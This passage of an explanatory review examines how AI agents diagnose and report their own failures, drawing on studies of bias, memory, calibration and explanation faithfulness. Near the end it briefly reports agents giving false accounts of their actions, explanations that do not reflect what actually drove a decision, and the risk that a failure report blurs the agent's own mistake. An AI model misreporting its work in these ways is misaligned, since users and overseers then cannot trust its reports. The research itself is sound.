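| Social | Filling a gap in a story with a stereotype | +5.9 points |
| Information processing | Preferring whichever product comes first | −1.1 points |
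| Judgement | Moving an estimate towards an irrelevant number | −4.4 points |

The score for response bias measures how little the choice depends on an option's position, and the other three scores measure accuracy. Each effect is the difference between a neutral and a biased condition, so 40.5 points isn't necessarily the gain over an ordinary prompt. The first and third examples both involve the order of the options, yet the prompts helped with only one, so success against one bias doesn't reliably predict success against a similar one.

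The prompts backfired on the judgement family, which is the most relevant to diagnosis because it includes anchoring. Huang and colleagues don't establish why. In a later experiment, their debiasing text for this family said that similar past situations "do not reliably predict future performance". That would often be bad advice for an agent whose test suite has just failed, because its own last edit is a likely cause.

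### Giving a model longer to think

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether more reasoning before answering makes models less biased, as it should if their judgements are hasty. It used 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had two versions, one of which included something irrelevant, such as a number that might serve as an anchor. Seven models answered on a numbered scale. The bias score is the shift in the average answer between the two versions, as a fraction of the scale.

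In Kraishan's experiment, anchors shifted the answers of all seven models towards the irrelevant number, by an average of 16% of the scale. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce any model's bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 provides the clearest test because it went from no reasoning to an average of about 620 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) as its limit rose. Its bias stayed about the same. For the other reasoning models, the limit was a poor measure of how much they reasoned. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every setting above zero, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model had used.

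In another condition, the models had to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but only by 1.5% of the scale, or about a tenth of the anchoring effect. With so few scenarios, the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Kraishan contrasts this with the failure of longer reasoning, but the test of reasoning length might not have detected a reduction this small.

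Every model showed the reverse of the human pattern on four of the other five biases, including confirmation bias, although the reversal was statistically reliable only for the framing effect (a change in choice when the same outcome is presented as a gain or a loss). A warning designed for people could push a model with a reversed bias further from a neutral answer.

None of these models could run a test or look anything up. Their longest reasoning averaged about 3,400 tokens, far less than an agent may produce during a long task. The study is evidence that more reasoning alone won't remove an anchor, but it didn't test agents that use the extra time to gather evidence.

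### One explanation in memory

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an early scaffold for learning from failure, had a model read the record of a failed attempt and write down what went wrong and what to do next time. The scaffold added this text to the agent's prompt for the next attempt. It usually kept the last one to three reflections, but it kept no list of competing causes.

In one example, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp in a simulated room. It found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then went to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp from there. Afterward, the agent wrote in its reflection that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went to desk 1, still took the mug first, and completed the task by turning on the lamp, so the order had not been the problem. The correct note about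 the lamp's location, which the agent had stored along with the doubtful explanation, seems to have helped.

Shinn and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the effect of explanations from that of new evidence. GPT-4 wrote solutions to 50 hard programming problems, with or without tests it wrote itself and with or without reflections.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60% |
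| Reflections without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflections | 60% |
| Tests and reflections | 68% |

Explanations helped only when the model had test results to explain. Without tests, it could not identify solutions that were already correct, and it damaged some of them. Each gap of eight percentage points represents only four problems, so the pattern needs more support, but few studies of agents include all four combinations of with and without tests and with and without explanations.

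If the stored explanation is wrong, the agent acts on it in the next attempt and may never try the action that would disprove it. When the agent fails again, the model writes its next reflection with the old one in its context and is likely to repeat the same explanation.

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) found this pattern in old Reflexion logs from GPT-3.5. Of 50 household tasks that needed at least one reflection, 16 had "frozen" memories, in which at least half of the later reflections were near-copies of earlier ones. In the 121 reflections from those 16 tasks, the agent never named the object it was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though every attempt began with the correct instructions.

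Erasing the memory before each attempt let the agent immediately solve two of the 16 tasks, which had taken it seven and eight attempts with the memory. The stored explanations probably did harm in those two cases. The agent failed the other 14 tasks even without memory. It is unclear how much memory mattered in those 14, because Dixit and colleagues report conflicting results for the original runs. They say the 16 tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve, but also count none of them as solved within ten.

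They then replaced the agent's free-form diagnosis with facts that a program extracted from the log, such as which action had drawn the reply "Nothing happens" from the environment. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0 to 86%. Part of that rise is unsurprising because the new prompt also repeated the task description. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory. The extracted facts stopped it from repeating a false diagnosis but didn't give it the skills it lacked.

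*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a stricter rule for what an agent may store. For example, the agent could save a reflection that a service is unreliable only if it cited three specific failures. This would block baseless generalisations, but all three failures could share a cause that the agent has misread.

### Checking lessons before storing them

In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a stored lesson recommends the mistake the agent has just made. In their example, a customer-service agent tries to charge a reservation change to a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the system rejects the payment, the agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order and saves advice to reorder them and try again.

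In their alternative, two different models each attempt every task twice. A third model compares the four runs and proposes lessons, and the scaffold stores a lesson only if both original models approve it. Three people checked lessons from a set of retail tasks without knowing which method had produced each one.

| How the lessons were made | Runs per task | Lessons that endorsed a mistake | Later success on customer-service tasks |
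|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | – | – | 76.4% |
| The agent reflects on its own run | 1 | 22% | 77.7% |
| The same model compares its runs | 4 | 11% | 82.3% |
| Different models run, compare and approve | 4 | 5% | 86.6% |

The third row is meant to control for extra computation. Going from one run to four was associated with half as many bad lessons, but the method of extracting lessons also changed. The further drop from 11% to 5% can't come from more runs, because both methods used four. It could come from the variety of models or from the approval step, which itself takes some extra computation.

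A second comparison tests the approval step alone. From one fixed pool of proposed lessons, the reviewers kept a set that was 96.5% correct, while a random selection of the same size was 80.0% correct. The reviewers also threw away 18% of the correct lessons, which seems acceptable for a memory that an agent will consult many times. The success rates were measured on the same tasks that had produced the lessons, so they are weaker evidence about new tasks.

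### A reasoner, a list and a challenger

Marozzo and Liò built a troubleshooting system, the Solution Investigator Agent, that considers several possible causes throughout an investigation. It gives the same underlying model three roles. Their running example is a water pump that sometimes fails to start because of a worn starting capacitor, the part that gives the motor its initial push.

1. A reasoner interviews the user, one question at a time, and proposes a diagnosis.
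2. An investigator builds a list of causes from the user's original description alone, with a weight for each cause and an entry for "other cause".
3. The investigator goes through the interview answers in order. Before each one, a challenger states what finding would count against the leading cause. The pump's normal flow once it is running, for instance, would count against a permanent blockage.
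4. The investigator updates the weights after each informative answer and may add a new cause.
5. The investigator makes its own diagnosis. If this differs from the reasoner's, the challenger asks a question whose answer should separate them. If the two agree, it looks for a rival that nobody has challenged yet.
6. The reasoner's diagnosis is the default. The investigator's replaces it only if a judge, who sees the two without labels, can cite an observation that favours the investigator's and a separate check confirms the citation.

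The weight update has the same form as Bayes' rule, but replaces the likelihood with a factor for how well the new answer fits each cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty pressure switch has a weight of 0.5, the capacitor 0.3 and "other cause" 0.2. The challenger's question is whether the motor hums or is silent when it fails to start. It hums, so power is reaching the motor, which counts against the switch. With a factor of 0.5 for the switch and 1 for the rest, the new weights are 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The capacitor now has the highest weight, but a jammed mechanism would also make the motor hum, so there is still another possible cause for the challenger to check.

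The reasoner isn't given the list or its weights, so the system gets a second opinion that the list hasn't influenced. Both opinions come from the same model, though, and may share its misunderstandings.

### Listing the right cause and choosing it

Marozzo and Liò collected 303 forum threads in which people had solved a technical problem. They ran their comparison on 100 of these, chosen because they had plenty of diagnostic detail and a clear solution. A model without access to the solution played the user and answered questions using the thread. Another model call scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the reported fix. The scores give partial credit, so they aren't percentages of correct answers.

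| Method | Questions asked | Causes recorded | Best recorded cause | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 4.3 | 81.2 | 67.3 |
| Reasoning without questions | 0 | 4.5 | 81.0 | 67.5 |
| Up to five questions | 5.0 | 4.5 | 83.3 | 72.3 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 2.5 | 21.0 | 84.0 | 61.5 |
| Solution Investigator Agent | 5.2 | 9.0 | 89.2 | 79.2 |

Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores many lines of reasoning and prunes the weak ones, listed more than twice as many causes as any other method in the table, but its final diagnoses were worse than direct answers. The longer list was slightly more likely to include a good explanation, but the model then chose badly from it, much as the medical students in Dublin and Berlin did.

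The Solution Investigator Agent also scored ten points lower on the cause it chose than on the best cause it recorded. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, because a thread may not contain the observation needed to choose between the causes.

These rows help separate the possible sources of the gain. Asking the model to reason about competing explanations, with no new information, added almost nothing to a direct answer, while letting it ask five questions added five points. The Solution Investigator Agent asked about the same number of questions and scored another 6.9 points higher, so the number of questions can't explain its advantage. It may have asked better questions, made better use of the answers, or gained from its many additional model calls. Giving the simpler methods a transcript of its interviews would show how much the questions themselves contributed.

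A version of the reasoner that could ask questions but had no separate investigator or challenger scored 72.8 with 3.7 questions. The full system still scored 6 to 8 points higher than this version when Marozzo and Liò replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5 as the underlying model.

Marozzo and Liò also removed parts of the system one at a time. The final score fell from 79.2 to 74.0 without the challenger's critique, to 75.0 without the follow-up questions, and to 76.0 without the final comparison of the two diagnoses. Removing that comparison left the recorded causes as good as before, so it affected only the choice between them. Removing the weight updates hardly changed the score. These losses can't be added up because the parts overlap. The six reported losses total 22.4 points, nearly twice the system's advantage over a direct answer.

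### When the user has a theory

A user may anchor the agent by offering a theory, such as "I think the valve is faulty", rather than an observation, such as "The pump hums but doesn't start". The Solution Investigator Agent may put the user's theory on its list but doesn't count it as evidence.

Marozzo and Liò tested this on ten cases, each with and without a plausible but wrong theory from the user. The wrong theories lowered the average final score from 80.0 to 76.0, and the agent adopted the wrong cause in two of the ten cases. The score for the best cause it recorded also fell, from 90.0 to 85.0, so the theories affected the agent's search for causes as well as its final choice. With only ten cases and no other method tested the same way, it is unknown whether separating theories from observations made this agent more resistant to wrong theories than a plain prompt would have.

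Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, describe a system that diagnoses software failures in driverless mining trucks. It starts from a short report, which may include a guess about the cause, and a recording of the truck's run. They keep that guess out of most of the investigation, partly because Riddell and colleagues had found that anchoring predicted wrong diagnoses.

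One model call rewrites the report in neutral terms and stores any guess about the cause separately. Only one analyst, running in its own session, receives the guess, and it must look for evidence for and against that guess. Up to four other analysts work from the neutral description and a shared timeline of events. One builds a tree of conditions that could have led to the failure, another looks for unconventional explanations, a third traces the code, and a fourth checks recent changes. The system merges their hypotheses and gives a higher rank to those that several analysts reached.

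In one incident, a truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp and, in some repeat runs, drove onto it. The person who reported it had seen the truck briefly exceed the limit and blamed the speed control. The real fault was that going over a certain speed switched off the search for terrain the truck couldn't drive on, so the software stopped detecting the edge. A single agent followed the reporter's theory in all three of its hypotheses. In the larger system, which used the same model and tools, an analyst that had never seen the theory found the real fault.

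That analyst succeeded partly because the neutral description still mentioned the excess speed. If the rewrite had removed that observation along with the theory, the analyst would have lost its main clue.

In another incident, only the analyst that received the reporter's theory produced a hypothesis that both human experts gave the top score, so discarding the theory would have lost the right answer. People who work with a system every day often know things that aren't in its logs, so it makes sense to investigate their theories separately instead of ignoring them.

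These two cases illustrate the idea but don't measure its effect. Only six of the 12 incidents came with a theory, and Seegers and colleagues never ran the full system with the theory visible to every analyst. Their single agent also had a different prompt and a smaller budget than the full system. Across the 12 incidents, the full system named a faulty file among its top three hypotheses in ten, and the single agent did so in eight. That difference could be due to chance.

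Ranking explanations by agreement can also place the correct one too low. In the ramp incident, it came third because only one analyst had found it. All the analysts use the same model and read the same timeline, so three of them may agree because they made the same mistake. An agent should give such agreement less weight, as it would with repeated runs of the same test.

### A panel of simulated doctors

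Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, also includes a role for challenging the leading diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult published medical cases. The model begins with two or three sentences about a patient and must request any other finding from a second model, which holds the case file. The researchers add up the price of the tests.

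One model plays a panel of five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis tracks the three most likely diagnoses and their probabilities. Dr. Test-Chooser selects up to three tests that should distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and suggests tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong. Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and Dr. Checklist looks for mistakes in the panel's requests.

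| System | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 as a panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

For o3, the panel reached about the same accuracy with 40% less spending. The saving was statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy wasn't. Since the panel spent less, it must have chosen its evidence better rather than bought more of it. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The panel considered poisoning in the first round, asked about it, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. With the simple prompt, o3 pursued a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

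Combining several panels was significantly more accurate than plain o3, but it also adds computation and pools the tests that all the panels ordered. Nori and colleagues don't report the accuracy of several plain o3 runs combined, so the last few points of accuracy may not come from the panel structure.

Most other models, which started from lower scores, became significantly more accurate when run as panels. After reading cases in which the panel and the simple prompt disagreed, the researchers attributed this partly to Dr. Challenger, but they didn't test a panel without that role. Their explanation is plausible, because removing the challenger from Marozzo and Liò's system lowered its score by about five points out of 100. The simple prompt was also very short, and a single prompt that asked for a ranked list and cheap tests might have closed part of the gap.

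### Debuggers that keep several hypotheses

Two debugging systems give a clearer view of which parts of an investigation matter, because their developers removed the parts one by one.

*FVDebug* (Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues, 2025) diagnoses faults in chip designs. When a design breaks a rule, checking software records the signals that led to the violation. FVDebug turns this record into a graph of which event caused which. A model then generates arguments for and against each event being suspicious, and follows the graph from each suspicious event to develop a separate hypothesis.

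On 38 real faults, the system's first proposed repair worked 71.1% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a model that received the record and the code directly. Without the arguments for and against, it worked 63.2% of the time, a difference of three faults. Removing those arguments barely changed the quality of the best hypothesis (0.956 and 0.953 out of 1, as scored by a model), but it made the ranking worse. Removing the exploration of separate hypotheses lowered the quality of the best one to 0.795. In this system, following up each suspicion along the graph produced the good explanations, and the balanced prompt probably helped choose between them.

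*Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (Samir and Rahman, 2026) presents CogniGent, which looks for the file that contains a reported bug. One agent writes a hypothesis for each suspicious piece of code. Other agents test each hypothesis by reading the code that the suspicious piece calls, and an observer judges the results. The score below runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the faulty files are nearer the top of the list of suspected files.

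| Version | Score on 591 bug reports |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text search | 0.330 |
| Without investigation of the hypotheses | 0.360 |
| Without written hypotheses | 0.379 |
| Without the observer | 0.392 |
| Full system | 0.407 |

Investigating the hypotheses contributed more than writing them down. This is consistent with the forum cases, in which questions helped and a longer list alone did not. However, CogniGent never runs the code, so it investigates only by reading more of it. Removing the investigation step also removes computation, and neither set of experiments includes a version that uses the same amount of computation for something else.

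### Costs and a fairer comparison

The mining-truck system costs a median of $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. Over 12 incidents, that is roughly $93 more to find two more faulty files, or about $46 each, which is little compared with the cost of an engineer's time if the advantage is real. But $8.69 would also pay for about nine runs of the single agent. Merging and ranking the hypotheses from nine such runs would show whether the different roles help or whether more attempts are enough.

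In an earlier version, Seegers and colleagues had every analyst search the recording independently, at a median cost of about $21. They later cut this by more than half by having mostly conventional software extract the relevant events once, before the analysts start. But all the analysts now depend on the same extraction, and the timeline it gives them may omit a cause that leaves no visible anomaly.

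CogniGent costs about a quarter of a cent and takes about three minutes per bug report. MAI-DxO spends about 15 cents per case on model computation and can save thousands of dollars on tests. Long deliberation about what to do next can be similarly worthwhile for an agent whose next test is a two-hour rebuild or a request to a busy colleague. If the next test takes ten seconds, running it will usually be quicker than deliberating.

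Questions also take up people's time. In a small trial by Marozzo and Liò, ten technically trained users preferred the Solution Investigator Agent overall but rated its time efficiency at 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for a direct answer. They trusted its solutions more, at 4.5 compared with 2.9. The trial didn't check whether those solutions were right, and the users' trust doesn't show that they were, since the doctors who liked the SLOW checklist overestimated their own accuracy.

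## How should an agent report uncertainty about why it failed?

Someone reading an agent's explanation of a failure usually has to decide what to do next, such as whether to rebuild the environment or undo the agent's work. A probability for each candidate cause helps them decide, but only if the probabilities are roughly right.

### Calibration and the Brier score

An agent is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to possible causes match how often those causes turn out to be correct. For example, over many failures, causes it assigned a probability of 0.3 should be correct about 30% of the time. This applies to every entry on its list, including "something else".

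Expected calibration error is a common summary of calibration. To calculate it in tests of medical diagnosis, *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) sorts predictions into ten ranges of confidence and compares the confidence in each range with the share of correct answers. Reports can have zero error and still not be useful. If the environment causes 30% of failures, an agent that reports "environment, 0.3" every time is perfectly calibrated for that cause, but nobody can use its reports to tell which failures the environment caused.

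The Brier score penalises poor calibration and also this kind of uninformative report. If an agent reports probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_n$, its penalty is

$$B = \sum_i (q_i - o_i)^2$$

where $o_i$ is 1 for the real cause and 0 for the others. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2.

Suppose the agent believes that three causes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and reports those probabilities. The penalty is $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.26$ if the first cause is the real one, 0.86 if the second is, and 1.26 if the third is. Given the agent's beliefs, the expected penalty is 0.54. If the agent instead reports certainty in the first cause, the penalty is 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, so the expected penalty is $0.4 \times 2 = 0.80$.

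Honesty is the best policy for any set of beliefs $p_i$, because the expected penalty is

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2 + \sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2$$

Only the last term depends on what the agent reports, and it is zero when the report matches the agent's beliefs. But an agent that honestly reports 0.6 for causes that are real 35% of the time will still score badly, because its beliefs are wrong.

The Brier score also depends on how an agent divides probability among the alternatives. Suppose two agents both assign a probability of 0.6 to an outdated environment, but the real cause is an unreliable test. The agent that gave the unreliable test 0.3 gets a penalty of 0.86, and the one that gave it 0.1 gets 1.26. A measure that used only the leading cause would give both agents the same score. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a medical benchmark in which models divide probability among four diagnoses, reports that some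 models include a plausible diagnosis but distribute their confidence poorly across the alternatives.

### Are doctors calibrated?

In 2013 Meyer and colleagues gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests. Doctors did ask for more reference materials on the harder cases, so they were at least partly aware of the difficulty.

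Medical interns showed a similar pattern in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*. They were more than a third less accurate on difficult cases than on easy ones, but only about a seventh less confident. On easy cases, differences in confidence accounted for 6% of the differences in accuracy without feedback and up to 22% with it. On difficult cases, they accounted for only 1 or 2%, with or without feedback.

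For the residents in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, it was 3%. These percentages come from each doctor's average confidence and average accuracy, so they show whether the more confident doctors were more accurate, but not whether a doctor who is 70% sure is right 70% of the time. The residents also wanted to consult other resources almost as often when they were right (59% of cases) as when they were wrong (68%), a difference that could be due to chance.

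Poor calibration may come partly from a lack of knowledge. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, which reports a small dermatology experiment, concludes that doctors seem to need the same knowledge to judge a diagnosis as to make it. The paper also cites a review by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who found that warnings, rewards and clear instructions did little to reduce overconfidence. Telling an agent to "be well calibrated" may therefore not help much.

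### Agents' confidence in their own work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate how likely another agent built on the same model was to succeed at each of 100 hard software tasks. The estimating agent could read the code but not run it. During the task it saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the patch (the finished change to the code).

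| Model | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After the task | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The estimates fell during the work, by about as much in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed. Confidence rose again once the patch was finished. In one task, an agent that had seen only the task description gave a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer gave 82% after reading a plausible-looking patch that turned out to fail.

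Predictions were also unreliable when the models agreed. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Asking reviewers to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence. With the ordinary prompt, they gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success, compared with 45% with the bug-finding prompt. In one case, confidence dropped from 85% to 25% because the reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

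For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the bug-finding prompt lowered confidence in good and bad patches about equally. A formula that rescaled the original estimates to fit past results did much better, with a calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30. But rescaling can't help the reviewer recognise a bad patch. Given one successful and one failed patch, GPT-5.2 Codex's original review would rate the successful one higher only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

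Other research on agents also finds overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of asking agents for their confidence, and all three gave estimates above the actual success rate. The estimates were still useful for ranking tasks, which is more encouraging than the near-chance results from Kaddour and colleagues. Tools may add to overconfidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search, which often returns unreliable information, makes agents systematically overconfident.

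It may be better to estimate an agent's confidence from its trajectory than to rely on the confidence it states. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) collect signs of confidence from the whole trajectory and feed them to a simple statistical model. On eight benchmarks, this model was better calibrated than the other methods they tried. Developers can also use the outcomes of an agent's tasks to train the confidence it states.

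### Confidence in a diagnosis

All of these studies examined whether a task would succeed, not why it failed. Evidence on diagnosis comes mostly from medicine. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models on specialist exam questions and on descriptions of patients. One model, Jev, gave probabilities close to its actual accuracy on the exam questions but too high on the patient descriptions. Another, Clef, had the lowest calibration error on the patient descriptions but rarely reached the study's confidence threshold of 0.90 for accepting an answer, so most cases would be left to someone else.

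The same study included cases in which the right diagnosis wasn't among the options. Three of the nine combinations of model and set-up chose "None of the above". For the other six, the 0.90 threshold would still have let through a wrong answer. Handler and colleagues found the same tendency when they removed the correct option from exam questions.

### How often do current models guess?

The research firm Artificial Analysis regularly tests whether models admit that they don't know a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's benchmark, which covers 42 topics in six fields, including health, law and software engineering. The version in use since October 2026 has 3,000 questions.

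Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that always admits ignorance scores 0%, and one that always gives a wrong answer scores 100%.

In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Rates can change quickly between models. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

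A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has a high rate even though it answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its published scores imply that it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the rest, or about 12% of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer to only about 5% of all questions, although it gets just 58% right.

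These rates are only a partial guide to how a model will diagnose a failure. The questions test recall, whereas an agent has to infer a cause from evidence and can often run another test when it is unsure. The scoring also doesn't account for degrees of belief. A model that answered "probably the library version, 40%" and was wrong would presumably count as having hallucinated, although that answer may be what a user needs to hear. A wrong answer may also come from something false the model learned rather than from a guess. Jev's results show that good calibration on factual questions doesn't necessarily carry over to diagnosis.

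### What to put in a failure report

Take the failing test suite at the point where the agent has restored the old configuration file and seen the suite fail again. A report with a single narrative might read:

> The test suite failed because the environment has an old library version that is incompatible with the tests. Rebuilding the environment will fix this.

This is easy to read and may be right. But the agent gave an outdated environment a probability of only 0.43, so by its own estimate the report is more likely to be wrong than right. The same evidence supports this version instead:

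> I have not established the cause. The test suite fails with both the edited configuration file and the old one. The most likely cause is an outdated environment, but an unreliable test is almost as likely. I have restored the old file and saved a copy of the edited one beside it.

| Possible cause | Probability | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated environment | 45% | The suite fails even with the old file | None so far, but the agent hasn't checked the library versions |
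| Unreliable test | 40% | The suite fails even with the old file | The agent has seen two failures and no passes |
| The agent's edit | 5% | The agent first saw the failure after the edit | The suite fails without the edit |
| Cause unknown | 10% | No test has confirmed a listed cause | An old library or an unreliable test could explain both failures |

> I ran the full suite once with the edit and once without it. I did not run the suite before the edit, repeat any run on the same code, or test in a fresh environment. Ten runs with the old file in a fresh environment could change this conclusion. If all ten pass, the old environment probably caused the failure. A mixture of passes and failures would suggest that the test is unreliable. If all ten fail, "cause unknown" becomes the leading entry.

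The agent rounded the probabilities to the nearest 5% because they are based on numbers it guessed. The opening words, "Cause not established", mean that no entry is probable enough for the agent to present it as the answer. They don't refer to the "cause unknown" row.

The list of tests not run may be the most useful part of the report. From it, the user learns that nobody ran the suite before the edit, so the failure could be weeks old. If the agent has rerun the task with a suspected cause changed, the report should also give the results of reruns with nothing changed, in line with the reporting standard that Pakhomov and Nijkamp proposed.

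The closest published format is in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, where a model gives a set of suspect steps with a written rationale for each. Two of these steps can both be mistakes from different points of view. The probabilities in the example add up to 100% only because the agent assumes the failure had a single cause.

### Does the report reflect the agent's reasoning?

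In the example, the agent gives its edit only a 5% chance of having caused the failure because the suite fails without it. That is a good reason, but it may not be what lowered the number. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation, after it has produced the answer. This computation may not use the information that led to the answer, and the model may instead make up a plausible story.

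Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually drove the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test that changes one detail of the prompt and checks whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions that detail. In its example, a model judges a worker who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's verdict, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

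Models' explanations contain information about how they decide. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict how a model would answer altered versions of a question. For the best-performing models, seeing the model's explanation corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But some explanations were seriously misleading. When asked whether a car should swerve, one model gave an answer that contradicted its explanation after the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation of its choice.

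It is unclear whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer to it would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found mixed results among models above a modest level of ability. The two tests measure different skills, and the 12-point gain per doubling can't continue for long because the share can't exceed 100%.

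The same kind of test would work on a failure report. Someone could copy the agent's history, delete the result of the run with the old file, and ask for a new diagnosis. The probability that the edit caused the failure should return to about 50%, where it stood before that run. If it stays at 5%, something else was keeping it low. If the user had remarked that the environment was probably outdated, deleting that remark would show how much of the 45% came from it. Each version of the history needs several diagnoses because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input.

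A report can name the right cause without faithfully describing how the agent reached it, and that may be enough for someone who only wants the suite to pass. Faithfulness matters more when the suspected cause is the agent's own reasoning. A user can check a claim like "The library is two versions old", but "I skimmed the documentation" describes the agent's own processing, to which the agent may not have reliable access. Agents have also given false accounts of their actions, so the scaffold should fill in the report's list of tests from its own log.

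### The objection to long lists

A user with a broken test suite may not want to read about four possible causes, especially if an agent sends ten such reports a day. The simplest solution is for the agent to put its conclusion and recommended next step in the first few lines, with the table below for anyone who needs it. The agent can also merge causes that the same repair would fix.

*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes a principled way to decide how many suspect steps to list. The method uses past failures whose decisive steps are known to make each list just long enough to include the decisive step at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. Lists can therefore be shorter for clear failures than for confusing ones. The guarantee applies to the average over many similar runs, not to any particular run, and it depends on the decisive steps in the past failures having been identified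 correctly.

The space a report gives each possible cause should depend on the cause's potential harm as well as its probability. If there is a 2% chance that the test suite is deleting customers' records, the agent should say so near the top of the report, but it can leave out a harmless cause with the same probability.

A harder worry to answer is that a report naming the environment, the tests and the user's instructions alongside the agent's own edit could make the agent's mistake look like nobody's fault. Scoring the reported probabilities discourages this to some extent. An agent that believes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 but reports one third for each cause should expect a Brier penalty of 0.67, compared with 0.54 if it reports what it believes. But the report can be scored only if someone later finds the real cause, which often won't happen. The agent should therefore state any mistake it has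 confirmed in a plain sentence outside the table, such as "The agent edited the file without first running the suite", whether or not that mistake caused the failure.

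## Can training improve an agent's diagnosis of its own failures?

A scaffold that makes an agent consider several causes needs extra model calls at every failure. Training could teach the model to do this itself, if the training signal rewards correct diagnoses as well as finished tasks.

### What a reward for success leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training software adjusts its weights to make behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Suppose an agent wrongly blames its edit for the failing test suite and changes the setting, and the unreliable test then happens to pass. The agent receives the full reward, and training makes everything it did in that run slightly more likely, including the wrong explanation. An agent that correctly blames the unreliable test but runs out of time receives nothing. Rewarding successful repair would also reinforce some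 wrong diagnoses, since agents often repaired simulated organisms they had misdiagnosed.

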